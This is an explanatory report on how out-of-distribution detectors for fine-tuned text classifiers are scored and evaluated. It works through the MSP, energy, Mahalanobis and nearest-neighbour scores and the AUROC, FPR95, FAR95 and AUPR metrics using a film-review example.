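# How fine-tuned language models are tested for detecting unfamiliar inputs

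## What makes an input unfamiliar to a text classifier, and why detecting it matters

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. An ordinary text classifier assigns every text a label from a fixed list, even when none fits. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such texts so that the system can withhold its answer or send the text elsewhere. Researchers test detectors by treating one benchmark dataset as familiar and texts from other datasets as unfamiliar.

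Engineers at a film website who want to sort its reviews into positive and negative would usually start from a pre-trained language model such as RoBERTa, rather than train a classifier from scratch. RoBERTa, a widely used model from 2019, learned general patterns of English by filling in masked words across a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, needs no labels. The engineers then fine-tune the model by adding a small output layer for the two classes and continuing to train it on reviews that people have marked as positive or negative.

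After fine-tuning, a review passes through the classifier in stages. The model turns the text $x$ into an embedding $h(x)$, a list of several hundred numbers that works like a set of coordinates, with similar texts lying near each other. The output layer turns the embedding into one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, which can take any value. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

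$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The classifier answers with the more probable class.

Suppose a visitor types into the review box, "What's the best motorcycle for a beginner who loves long rides?" The two probabilities must sum to one, so the classifier labels the question whatever its subject. Words like "best" and "loves" can raise the positive logit much as they do in a review, and the classifier may well return "positive" at 98 percent. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute such confidence to the exponential in the softmax, which lets a small increase in one logit change the probabilities substantially and so makes near-uniform outputs uncommon. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91 percent.

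### What counts as in-distribution

Formally, the labelled reviews are a sample from a joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ over texts $X$ and labels $Y$, where the only labels are "positive" and "negative". An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source and the same classes as the fine-tuning data. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another source or belongs to a class outside the label set. A detector then consists of a function $s(x)$, which gives every input an OOD score, and a threshold $\lambda$:

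$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{OOD} & \text{if } s(x) > \lambda \\ \text{ID} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Engineers commonly set $\lambda$ so that the detector accepts 95 percent of ID texts, which requires no OOD examples. At this setting, the detector flags about one genuine review in twenty, however good the score is. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) note in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* that the right trade-off between missed OOD inputs and false alarms may depend on the application.

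Researchers cannot observe $P(X, Y)$ directly and have only a sample from it. Experiments therefore treat each dataset as a distribution and count a text as OOD if it comes from a different dataset than the training data. This is convenient, but it does not establish how much the two datasets differ in ways that matter to the classifier's users.

Whether an input counts as OOD depends on the fine-tuning data, not the pre-training corpus. RoBERTa's corpus very probably contained plenty of text about motorcycles, but the visitor's question is still OOD because the fine-tuning data consisted of film reviews. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) state this convention explicitly in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*. Defining OOD relative to the pre-training corpus would be hard because, as *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) points out, the training corpora of large language models are so immense that it is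 difficult to define precisely what they leave out. The convention does narrow "unfamiliar" to mean unfamiliar to the task, so a pre-trained model can have good embeddings for texts that count as OOD.

### Semantic shift and background shift

A book review differs in subject from the film reviews a classifier was trained on, though it may praise or condemn in the same words. A meal voucher request sent to a flight-booking system differs in what the sender wants. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) use this distinction to classify unfamiliar texts. They assume that a text's representation splits into semantic features $\phi_s$, which vary with the label, and background features $\phi_b$, whose distribution is the same for every label. In a sentiment task, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background.

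Background shift is a change in source, style or topic while the input still belongs to one of the trained classes. Arora and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on film reviews from IMDB that receives book reviews from GoodReads. Semantic shift means that the input belongs to none of the trained classes, as with the voucher request.

The split has a consequence for detection. By Bayes' rule, and because the two kinds of feature are independent by assumption,

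$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b \mid y)\, p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y)$$

The background factor drops out because it is the same for every $y$. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore carries no information about the background, so no detector built on it can pick up a pure background shift. When Arora and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 200 features, moving the background features further away did not help a detector that used the ideal classifier's confidence, while a detector that used the true density of the inputs did better under large background shifts. Real text doesn't separate cleanly into background features and features that depend on the label. Genre is one of their examples of a background feature, but horror films and documentaries probably don't get exactly the same share of bad reviews.

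The motorcycle question is harder to categorize. Zhou and colleagues count inputs from irrelevant tasks as semantic shift, since neither label applies. Arora and colleagues leave such cases out of their classification, arguing that users usually know what a system is for and rarely send it input meant for another task. The disagreement matters because many experiments in the field pair a sentiment dataset with texts from an unrelated task. If Arora and colleagues are right about users, a good result on such a pair shows that the detector can handle a situation that rarely occurs.

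Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the ID data. Near-OOD inputs are similar to it, and far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023), the far-OOD tests treat one dataset as ID and datasets built for different tasks as OOD. The near-OOD test uses the banking requests from CLINC150, a collection of user requests labelled by what the user wants, and treats half of the request types as ID and the other half as OOD. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) describes far-OOD detection as "relatively less challenging".

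Most papers draw the line between near and far OOD inputs by judgement, but the distance can be measured. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022), a study of images, uses the logarithm of the average probability with which a group of classifiers mistakes an OOD input for a given ID class. For handwritten digits against pictures of clothing, this was between −7.26 and −7.15, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a thousand. That put the pair on the far side of the paper's cut-off of −6.5, which is still a choice, but an explicit one.

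Unfamiliar text can be harder to detect when it resembles the training data. In an older experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to tag parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text, then tested it on tweets and weblog posts. The tagger's top probability averaged 81 percent on tweets and 93 percent on weblogs, which are closer in style to newswire. Its confidence separated tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.61 for weblogs. AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, where 0.5 is guessing.

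### Why deployed systems need detection

Mislabelling a question about motorcycles does little harm on a film website, but the same failure is more serious when someone acts on the label. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe a medical model that keeps returning confident diagnoses for difficult cases that it should flag for a person. Uppaal and colleagues list both finance and medicine as fields where unreliable predictions could be harmful.

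The problem is most concrete in customer service. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) observes that developers train a dialogue system on a finite list of intents, the things a customer might want done, but customers can send any request. Without a detector, the flight-booking system that receives the voucher request picks the known intent with the highest logit, and may start a booking that nobody asked for. With a detector, it can ask the customer for more information or hand over to a member of staff. Zhou and colleagues add that it could pass the request to another model that covers it. The medical and flight-booking cases are hypothetical illustrations of how harm could occur, and they don't show how often it does.

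Deployed systems also have to cope with a world that changes after training. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, sort such changes by which part of the distribution moves, and the sorting is useful here because a detector that looks at one input at a time can catch only some of them:

- Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same. Reviews fill up with new slang, for instance. A detector has something to find, since the texts themselves look different.
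- Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change. If a run of bad films turns nine reviews in ten negative, each review still looks like an ordinary negative review, and no single one of them is unfamiliar.
- Under concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. Yang and colleagues mention a model trained before 2023 that receives a question about which team Lionel Messi plays for, and favours Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. The wording of the question is as familiar as ever, so an OOD score computed from it has no reason to rise.

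Monitoring for drift therefore needs more than an OOD detector. Somebody has to check fresh labels as well.

OOD generalisation, which is often discussed alongside detection, means staying accurate on inputs from a new source. Lang and colleagues distinguish the two by the label set, which stays the same in generalisation and gains unknown classes in detection. The two goals can conflict under background shift. When Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, a dataset of short movie reviews, the model correctly labelled 93.8 percent of held-out SST-2 texts and 94.4 percent of Yelp reviews of businesses. A detector that flagged every Yelp review would be perfect by the definition of OOD, but it would discard answers that were nearly all correct.

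Selective prediction means abstaining when the answer is likely to be wrong, wherever the input comes from. A lukewarm film review is hard to label even though it is familiar, whereas the classifier labels the unfamiliar motorcycle question without any sign of difficulty. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting wrong answers and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate problems but used the same score for both, the classifier's top probability. For a simple sentiment classifier trained on IMDB, that score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82, and IMDB reviews from customer reviews of products with an AUROC of 0.95. The second figure is higher, but product reviews also express sentiment, so the classifier may have labelled many of them correctly.

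### Four standard scores, worked through on one example

In all the formulas below, a higher score means a more unfamiliar input.

Suppose for simplicity that embeddings have only two coordinates, $h_1$ for sentiment and $h_2$ for how much a text resembles a film review. (The coordinates of real embeddings have no such clear meanings.) Positive training reviews average (3, 4) and negative ones average (−3, 4). The output layer computes the positive logit as $h_1 + h_2$ and the negative logit as $-h_1 + h_2$. A new film review has the embedding (2, 4), so its logits are 6 and 2. The motorcycle question has the same sentiment coordinate but resembles a review much less. Its embedding is (2, 1), so its logits are 3 and −1.

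**Maximum softmax probability (MSP).** Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the probability of the top class as a baseline. Turned round so that high means unfamiliar, it becomes

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)$$

With two classes, the softmax depends only on the gap between the logits. The gap is 4 for both texts, so both get a top probability of $1/(1 + e^{-4}) = 0.982$ and the same MSP score of 0.018.

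**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the size of the logits:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

(The general form has a temperature parameter, here set to 1.) For the review this is $-\log(e^6 + e^2) = -6.02$, and for the question $-\log(e^3 + e^{-1}) = -3.02$. The question has the higher energy and so the higher OOD score. Liu and colleagues also show that MSP misses this difference because the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. That sum is −6.02 + 6 for the review and −3.02 + 3 for the question, which are both −0.02, so the size of the logits cancels. They found the same pattern in a real classifier of photographs. The top probabilities were 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for an unfamiliar one, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

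The energy score's advantage is not guaranteed, because fine-tuning does not directly fix the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to both logits would lower the energy by 10 without changing the probabilities or the usual training loss. Liu and colleagues argue that training still pushes the energy of ID data down, because it raises the logit of the correct class. Their measurements on images mostly support the score. With CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, as the ID data, energy cut the average FPR95 (the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95 percent of ID inputs) from MSP's 51 percent to 33 percent. However, its AUROC was lower than MSP's on two of the six OOD datasets.

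**Mahalanobis distance.** The next score ignores the logits and works on the embedding. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together, which records how widely the embeddings spread around their class means in each direction. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by that spread:

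$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \,(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

(Strictly, this is the squared distance, which ranks inputs the same way.) Suppose the training reviews have a variance of 1 in the sentiment coordinate and 0.25 in the other, with no correlation between the two. The film review differs from the positive mean by 1 in sentiment and 0 in the other coordinate, so its score is 1²/1 + 0 = 1. The question differs by 1 in sentiment and 3 in the other coordinate, so its score is 1²/1 + 3²/0.25 = 37. Most of the 37 comes from dividing by 0.25, which is small because film reviews vary little in the second coordinate.

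**Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.** The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on image embeddings and found that the classes did not have that shape. Their alternative makes no assumption about it. It shrinks or stretches every embedding to length 1, written $z$, and measures the distance from the new input to the k-th closest training example:

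$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

Take $k = 1$ and suppose one stored review sits at each class mean. Scaled to length 1, the nearest stored review, (3, 4), becomes (0.6, 0.8). The film review becomes (0.45, 0.89), which is 0.18 away from it, and the question becomes (0.89, 0.45), which is 0.46 away. In practice $k$ is larger. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for a version with 100 classes.

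| OOD score (higher = more unfamiliar) | Film review | Motorcycle question |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Energy | −6.02 | −3.02 |
| Mahalanobis | 1 | 37 |
| Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The example is built to favour the last three scores, because the question differs from the reviews only in a coordinate that the softmax cancels. If the question had landed at (0, 4), midway between the classes, MSP would have risen to its maximum of 0.5.

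The published versions of these formulas don't all use the same sign. Lee and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues set their thresholds on a quantity that is high for familiar inputs, so they put a minus sign in front of the distance or the energy. Zhou and colleagues and, more recently, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, use high scores for unfamiliar inputs. Either convention works, but two of the papers on text mix them. Uppaal and colleagues accept an input when its score is at or above the threshold, but print the Mahalanobis score without a minus sign. Taken literally, their rule could accept the motorcycle question at 37 and reject the film review at 1. Zhou and colleagues print a minus sign that gives unfamiliar inputs low scores instead of high ones. These errors are almost certainly only in the printed formulas, because reversing a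 score turns an AUROC of 0.98 into 0.02, and both papers report near-perfect detection with this distance.

Even with the correct signs, the choice of score remains open, and the evidence for that choice depends heavily on the unfamiliar data. Sun and colleagues compared scores on one CIFAR-10 classifier, using the threshold that accepts 95 percent of ID images. At that threshold, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 29 percent of OOD images on average, and the Mahalanobis score accepted 38 percent. The Mahalanobis figure ranged from 6 percent on one OOD dataset to 84 percent on another.

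## How detection is measured, and how the same scores can look good or bad

An OOD score only ranks inputs. To measure how well it separates ID from OOD inputs, researchers score a test set of each and summarise how much the two sets of scores overlap. The common summaries are AUROC, FPR95, FAR95 and AUPR. They can give very different impressions of the same detector, and some of the names have different meanings in different papers.

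### One ranking, four measures

Suppose the engineers at the film website test a detector on 20 film reviews (ID) and 20 texts from elsewhere (OOD). They sort all 40 by OOD score, from least to most unfamiliar, and get this order:

$$\underbrace{\text{ID}}_{3}\quad\underbrace{\text{OOD}}_{3}\quad\underbrace{\text{ID}}_{16}\quad\underbrace{\text{OOD}}_{17}\quad\underbrace{\text{ID}}_{1}$$

Three of the outside texts look more like film reviews than most of the real reviews do. One real review, perhaps written in verse, looks stranger than anything else in the test.

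**AUROC** compares OOD texts with ID texts in pairs, so the engineers can compute it by counting the pairs in which the OOD text scores higher. There are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs in all. Each of the three review-like OOD texts outranks 3 reviews, which gives 9 correct pairs. Each of the other 17 outranks 19 reviews, which gives 323. The AUROC is therefore 332/400 = 0.83. (A tied pair, such as the film review and the motorcycle question under MSP, counts as half.)

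The full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from a second way to calculate the same number. The curve plots the share of OOD texts flagged against the share of reviews flagged as the threshold gradually drops from the top of the ranking. The detector flags the verse review before any OOD text, so the curve starts by running along the bottom to 0.05. It then climbs to 0.85 as the detector flags 17 OOD texts, stays level for the next 16 reviews, and reaches 1 with the last three OOD texts. The area under the curve is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.83.

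**FPR95** is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of ID inputs. Here that means accepting 19 of the 20 reviews, so the threshold sits just above the block of 16. The detector also accepts 3 of the 20 OOD texts, which fall below the threshold, so the FPR95 is 15 percent.

**FAR95** is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold flags 95 percent of OOD inputs, which here means 19 of the 20 OOD texts. Starting from the top, the detector flags the verse review and 17 OOD texts. To reach two more OOD texts, it must first flag all 16 reviews in the middle. It therefore flags 17 of the 20 reviews, which gives a FAR95 of 85 percent.

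So the detector misses 15 percent of OOD texts at the FPR95 threshold and rejects 85 percent of genuine reviews at the FAR95 threshold. AUROC doesn't show which of these two error rates is high. A second detector that ranked the texts as 1 OOD, 17 ID, 16 OOD, 3 ID and 3 OOD would also get 332 of the 400 pairs right, but its FPR95 would be 85 percent and its FAR95 15 percent.

The two 95 percent measures are also sensitive to a few extreme inputs. If two of the three review-like texts ranked as high as the 17, the first detector's FAR95 would fall from 85 percent to 5 percent, while its AUROC would rise only from 0.83 to 0.91. In a larger test set, one or two texts are less likely to cause such a jump, but FAR95 still depends on how the detector ranks the hardest 5 percent of the OOD set.

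**AUPR**, the area under the precision-recall curve, requires choosing a positive class, the one the detector is supposed to find. With OOD as positive, precision is the share of flagged texts that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD texts that are flagged. AUPR averages the precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. It is commonly computed by going down the ranking and averaging the precision at each OOD text. The verse review comes first, so the precisions start at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and continue to 17/18. After the 16 reviews they drop to 18/35, 19/36 and 20/37. Their average is 0.80.

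With ID as the positive class, the count starts with the input ranked most familiar. The first three precisions are 1, the next sixteen rise from 4/7 to 19/22, and the verse review comes last at 20/40. Their average is 0.79, so the choice of positive class hardly matters in a test with equal numbers of each class, but it matters a great deal when the sets differ in size.

### Why AUPR depends on the size of the test sets

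If the test included ten copies of every film review in the example, it would have 200 ID texts and still 20 OOD texts. The same detector would get the same AUROC, FPR95 and FAR95, because each is calculated from proportions within a single class. But each review that the detector ranks too high would now produce ten false alarms instead of one, so the AUPR with OOD as the positive class would fall from 0.80 to 0.38. With ID as the positive class, it would rise from 0.79 to 0.97.

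The chance level changes too, because a detector that guesses gets an AUPR equal to the share of positives in the test set (*Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees*, 2020). In the enlarged test, chance is 0.09 when OOD inputs are the positives and 0.91 when ID inputs are, so 0.38 is well above chance and 0.97 is less impressive than it looks.

Uppaal and colleagues report a real case of this. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews from IMDB with the usual classification loss (cross-entropy), treated the short film reviews of SST-2 as OOD, and scored inputs by distance to the nearest neighbour. The same scores gave these results:

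| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.865 |
| AUPR, ID as positive | 0.994 |
| AUPR, OOD as positive | 0.147 |

Seen alone, the 0.994 would suggest that the problem is solved, and the 0.147 that the detector is useless. Most of the difference comes from the sizes of the sets. The SST-2 test set has 1,821 texts, while IMDB has 25,000 or 50,000, since the paper doesn't make clear which part served as the ID test set. OOD texts therefore made up between 3.5 and 6.8 percent of the test. Guessing would give an AUPR of at least 0.93 with ID as the positive class, and at most 0.07 with OOD as the positive class. The detector is clearly better than guessing but far from good, which is consistent with its AUROC and its FPR95 of 74 percent.

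An AUPR score is nearly impossible to interpret unless the reader knows which class is positive and how large each set is. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports both AUPR-In and AUPR-Out, as do Uppaal and colleagues, which makes the positive class clear but not the set sizes.

### Similar names for opposite measures

A false positive is a negative input that the detector takes for a positive one, so the meaning of "false positive rate" depends on which class is positive. If ID is positive, a false positive is an OOD text that the detector accepts as ID, whereas if OOD is positive, it is a genuine review that the detector flags. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature on images, along with papers that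 don't specify which one they use. Their paper cites two well-known works whose "FPR@95" figures measure different things.

Papers on text also differ in which error they report and what they call it. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) fixes the share of OOD inputs caught and reports false alarms on ID inputs, under the name FAR95. Uppaal and colleagues fix the share of ID inputs accepted and report the OOD inputs that get through. Zhou and colleagues also use the name FAR95, but define it as the chance that an OOD input passes for ID when the true positive rate is 95 percent, which this report calls FPR95. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a filter for prompts sent to language models, uses FPR@95 for the fraction of safe prompts flagged when the filter catches 95 percent of harmful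 ones, which this report calls FAR95.

| Paper | Name in the paper | Held at 95% | Reported | Term used here | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | FAR95 | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged | FAR95 | 85% |
| Zhou and colleagues | FAR95 | ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted | FPR95 | 15% |
| Uppaal and colleagues | FPR95 | ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted | FPR95 | 15% |
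| Ganguly and colleagues | FPR@95 | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged | FAR95 | 85% |

The shared name "FAR95" can mislead readers who compare papers. Hendrycks and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa on SST-2 and scored inputs by MSP. Their average AUROCs are almost the same, at 88.7 and 88.9 percent, but the average "FAR95" is 43.0 percent in the earlier paper and 61.3 percent in the later one. The first figure counts false alarms and the second counts missed OOD texts, so they can't be compared directly. The papers also used partly different OOD datasets, which could explain some of the gap.

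Newer papers still define FPR95 in two ways. *GOLD* (2025), a study of OOD detection on graph data, first defines it as the false positive rate of OOD examples when the true positive rate of ID examples is 95 percent, then later in the same paragraph describes it as the probability of misclassifying ID samples as OOD. *What Information Matters?* (2026), also on graphs, gives only the second definition. AUROC doesn't have this problem because swapping the positive class and reversing the score doesn't change which pairs of ID and OOD examples are ranked correctly.

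The threshold behind FPR95 depends only on ID data, so engineers can set it before launch and use it in deployment, whereas the one behind FAR95 depends on the OOD test set. Hendrycks and colleagues tested against five OOD datasets, so the five FAR95 figures for one classifier come from five thresholds, and a deployed system can use only one of them. Zhou and colleagues and *What Information Matters?* describe their 95 percent measures as threshold-independent. This is true only in the sense that nobody has to pick a threshold by hand, because each figure still describes performance at a single threshold.

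### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Test sets often contain hundreds or thousands of OOD inputs, while a working system may meet very few. Suppose a detector flags 5 percent of ID inputs and catches 90 percent of OOD inputs, which corresponds to an FPR95 of 10 percent. The system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 1 percent are OOD:

- Of the 1,000 OOD inputs, the detector flags 900 and misses 100.
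- Of the 99,000 ID inputs, it flags 4,950.
- Of the 5,850 flags in total, 900 are right, or 15 percent.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs, $t$ the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ the share of ID inputs that it flags,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

On a benchmark with 50,000 inputs of each kind, the same detector would flag 45,000 OOD inputs and 2,500 ID inputs, so 95 percent of its flags would be correct. If only 1 percent of inputs were OOD, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate on ID inputs from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent to make even half the flags correct while still catching 90 percent of OOD inputs.

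Whether 15 percent is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged messages. If the flight-booking system asks the customer to rephrase, 4,950 unnecessary requests per 100,000 messages may be tolerable. If staff have to read every flagged message, they will read about 17 in 20 of them unnecessarily. The detector also reduces the OOD share of accepted messages from one in 100 to about one in 940.

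Plain accuracy is a poor guide here. The detector above classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 inputs correctly, or about 95 percent. A detector that never flagged anything would score 99 percent, because only 1 percent of the inputs are unfamiliar. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list this dependence on class balance as a drawback of detection accuracy.

Some researchers conclude that AUPR should replace or supplement AUROC when OOD inputs are rare. *GOLD* and *What Information Matters?* both argue that AUROC can be too optimistic in that situation. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the general claim that AUPR is the better measure whenever classes are imbalanced. It points out that AUROC has the same probabilistic meaning at any class balance, and that the precision-recall curve can be informative about a deployment even if the general claim is false. The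 objection seems right for OOD detection in particular, because the base rate that AUPR reflects is that of the test set. In the IMDB and SST-2 experiment, the 3.5 to 6.8 percent came from the sizes of two public datasets and is unrelated to how often a film website receives outside texts. It is more useful to take $t$ and $f$ at the intended threshold and put several plausible values of $\pi$ into the formula.

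### Setting a threshold without unfamiliar examples

The usual threshold accepts 95 percent of ID texts. To find it, engineers compute the OOD scores of labelled reviews held out from fine-tuning and choose the value that 95 percent of those scores fall below. The reviews should be new to the model because a fine-tuned model may place its own training texts unusually close to the class means, and a threshold based on those texts would reject too many later reviews. With 1,000 held-out reviews, the true share of false alarms will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of the intended 5 percent, but with only 20, one or two unusual reviews would determine the threshold.

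This procedure limits false alarms but not the share of OOD inputs accepted, which depends on where those inputs' scores fall. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) notes that in a standard image benchmark with CIFAR-10 as ID data, the share accepted at such thresholds ranged from 32 to 91 percent.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show that the share of OOD images a detector misses at a single threshold can vary widely between datasets. They set the threshold of ODIN, an image detector based on the top softmax probability, to accept 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images. The detector missed 4.3 percent of the images in a dataset of everyday objects, 11.4 percent in a dataset of scenes, and 50.9 percent in a dataset of house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was 0.90, which looks fairly good even though the detector missed about half of those images at this threshold.

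Humblot-Renaux and colleagues then set the threshold using a separate OOD dataset, CIFAR-100, which they kept out of the final test. The share of house numbers missed fell to 17.0 percent, but the share of familiar images flagged rose from 5 to 19.6 percent. Using OOD data this way reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and how well it works depends on whether the data resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. They recommend choosing the threshold from either ID data or a validation set of this kind, and using it for every OOD dataset in the final test.

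They also criticise AUROC for ignoring how far apart the scores are. Two detectors that rank every OOD input above every ID input get the same AUROC, even if one leaves a wide gap for the threshold and the other leaves almost none. Their measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), rewards a wide gap because it averages both error rates over all thresholds between 0 and 1. In their simulations, a detector with an AUROC above 0.95 had the worst AUTC of the nine detectors. They acknowledge as a weakness that rescaling the scores changes the AUTC even when the ranking stays the same. They also say it is an open question whether a wider gap on test data makes a detector more robust to new inputs.

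After launch, even the 5 percent false-alarm rate may rise, because covariate shift such as new slang can push more genuine reviews over the threshold. The OOD inputs can also change, for example when a link on another website sends thousands of visitors with questions about tickets.

One remedy is to have people label some inputs and to adjust the threshold as the labels come in. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), a person labels every flagged input and, with a small probability $p$, each accepted one. Accepted inputs must be checked because they include the OOD inputs that the detector missed. Suppose $p$ is one in ten, and people find 90 OOD inputs among the flagged ones and 1 among the accepted ones they checked. Since they checked about a tenth of the accepted inputs, the estimated number missed is about 10, and the estimated share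 missed is 10/(90 + 10), or 10 percent. The system adds a margin for sampling error and chooses the threshold that keeps this upper estimate below a limit, such as 5 percent.

Yamada and colleagues extend this by also retraining the score on the OOD inputs that people find. Their system flags everything at first, then relaxes the threshold as evidence accumulates. They prove that a variant of the method keeps the share of OOD inputs it misses below the limit with high probability, as long as the distributions of ID and OOD inputs stay fixed. When the OOD inputs change, the share can exceed the limit until the system adapts.

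Labelling every flagged input takes a lot of work, as the 5,850 flags in the example suggest. *CHILD* (2026), a study of medical deployment, instead sets a limit in advance on the share of inputs that physicians review. With a limit of 1 percent, the system could send them at most 1,000 of 100,000 inputs, and it has to decide whether to send each one as it arrives. The physicians give a diagnosis or judge whether the case falls within the system's intended use, and the system uses their answer to determine whether the input was ID. In the experiments, labels from existing benchmarks stood in for the physicians' answers, so the results don't account for physicians' mistakes and disagreements.

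### Why accuracy on familiar inputs belongs in the report

All the measures above treat the ID inputs as a single group. They record whether the detector accepted a review but not whether the classifier then labelled it correctly, so a model can score well on all of them and still classify reviews badly.

In an extreme case from Uppaal and colleagues, RoBERTa without any fine-tuning separated IMDB from SST-2 better than the fine-tuned model did, with a nearest-neighbour AUROC of 0.967 against 0.865. But it was only 50 percent accurate at telling positive IMDB reviews from negative ones, which is no better than chance, while the fine-tuned model reached 93.9 percent. A website couldn't replace the fine-tuned model with the untuned one, but it could use the untuned model as a detector alongside a separate classifier if it were willing to run two models.

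The same check is necessary whenever a method changes how the classifier trains, since the change may improve detection but make the classifier worse at its original task. Zhou and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The term barely changed the classifier's accuracy, which was 96.3 percent with it and 96.4 percent without it on SST-2, and 95.3 percent both times on IMDB.

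The share of genuine inputs that receive a correct answer depends on both the model's accuracy and the detector's threshold. If the fine-tuned IMDB model accepts 95 percent of genuine reviews and labels 93.9 percent of those correctly, about 89 percent of all genuine reviews receive a correct answer. This assumes that the detector is equally likely to flag reviews the model would have labeled correctly and reviews it would have mislabeled. If it mostly flags the latter, it rejects fewer reviews that the model would have labeled correctly.

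## Movie reviews as the reference, texts from other tasks as the unfamiliar inputs

Many text experiments pair a reference task with datasets that other researchers collected for unrelated purposes. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the practice goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". They reused existing datasets because earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary data. Movie reviews were the reference in their first text experiment, and later benchmarks also used them.

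Hendrycks and Gimpel used a very simple sentiment classifier, which turned each word of an IMDB review into 50 numbers, averaged these over the review and passed the result to a linear output layer. Besides product reviews, they tested it on snippets by professional film critics. Its highest class probability separated these snippets from full-length IMDB reviews with an AUROC of 0.94. The classifier was less confident about the snippets (63 percent on average) than about the IMDB reviews it got wrong (74 percent).

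They also made OOD sets by withholding some of a dataset's classes from training. When they held back 5 of the 20 subjects in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups, the AUROC was only 0.75. On Reuters news stories it was 0.92 with 2 of 8 subjects held back, and 0.95 with 12 of 52.

### One film-review classifier and five outside datasets

In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues brought the design to pre-trained models. They trained eleven kinds of classifier on SST-2, from a bag-of-words model, which only looks at which words occur in a text, to BERT and RoBERTa. Each classifier then scored the SST-2 test reviews and texts from five other datasets by MSP. The outside texts were:

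- posts from 20 Newsgroups, on subjects such as computer hardware, space and, as it happens, motorcycles;
- photo captions from Multi30K;
- the English half of WMT16, a translation dataset;
- sentence pairs from RTE and SNLI, two datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, with each pair joined into a single text.

The table gives FAR95 (false alarms on film reviews), followed by AUROC.

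| Outside texts | Bag of words | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 100% / 0.17 | 29% / 0.87 | 22% / 0.90 |
| Multi30K | 61% / 0.77 | 23% / 0.91 | 61% / 0.89 |
| RTE | 100% / 0.63 | 29% / 0.89 | 36% / 0.90 |
| SNLI | 81% / 0.56 | 28% / 0.90 | 29% / 0.92 |
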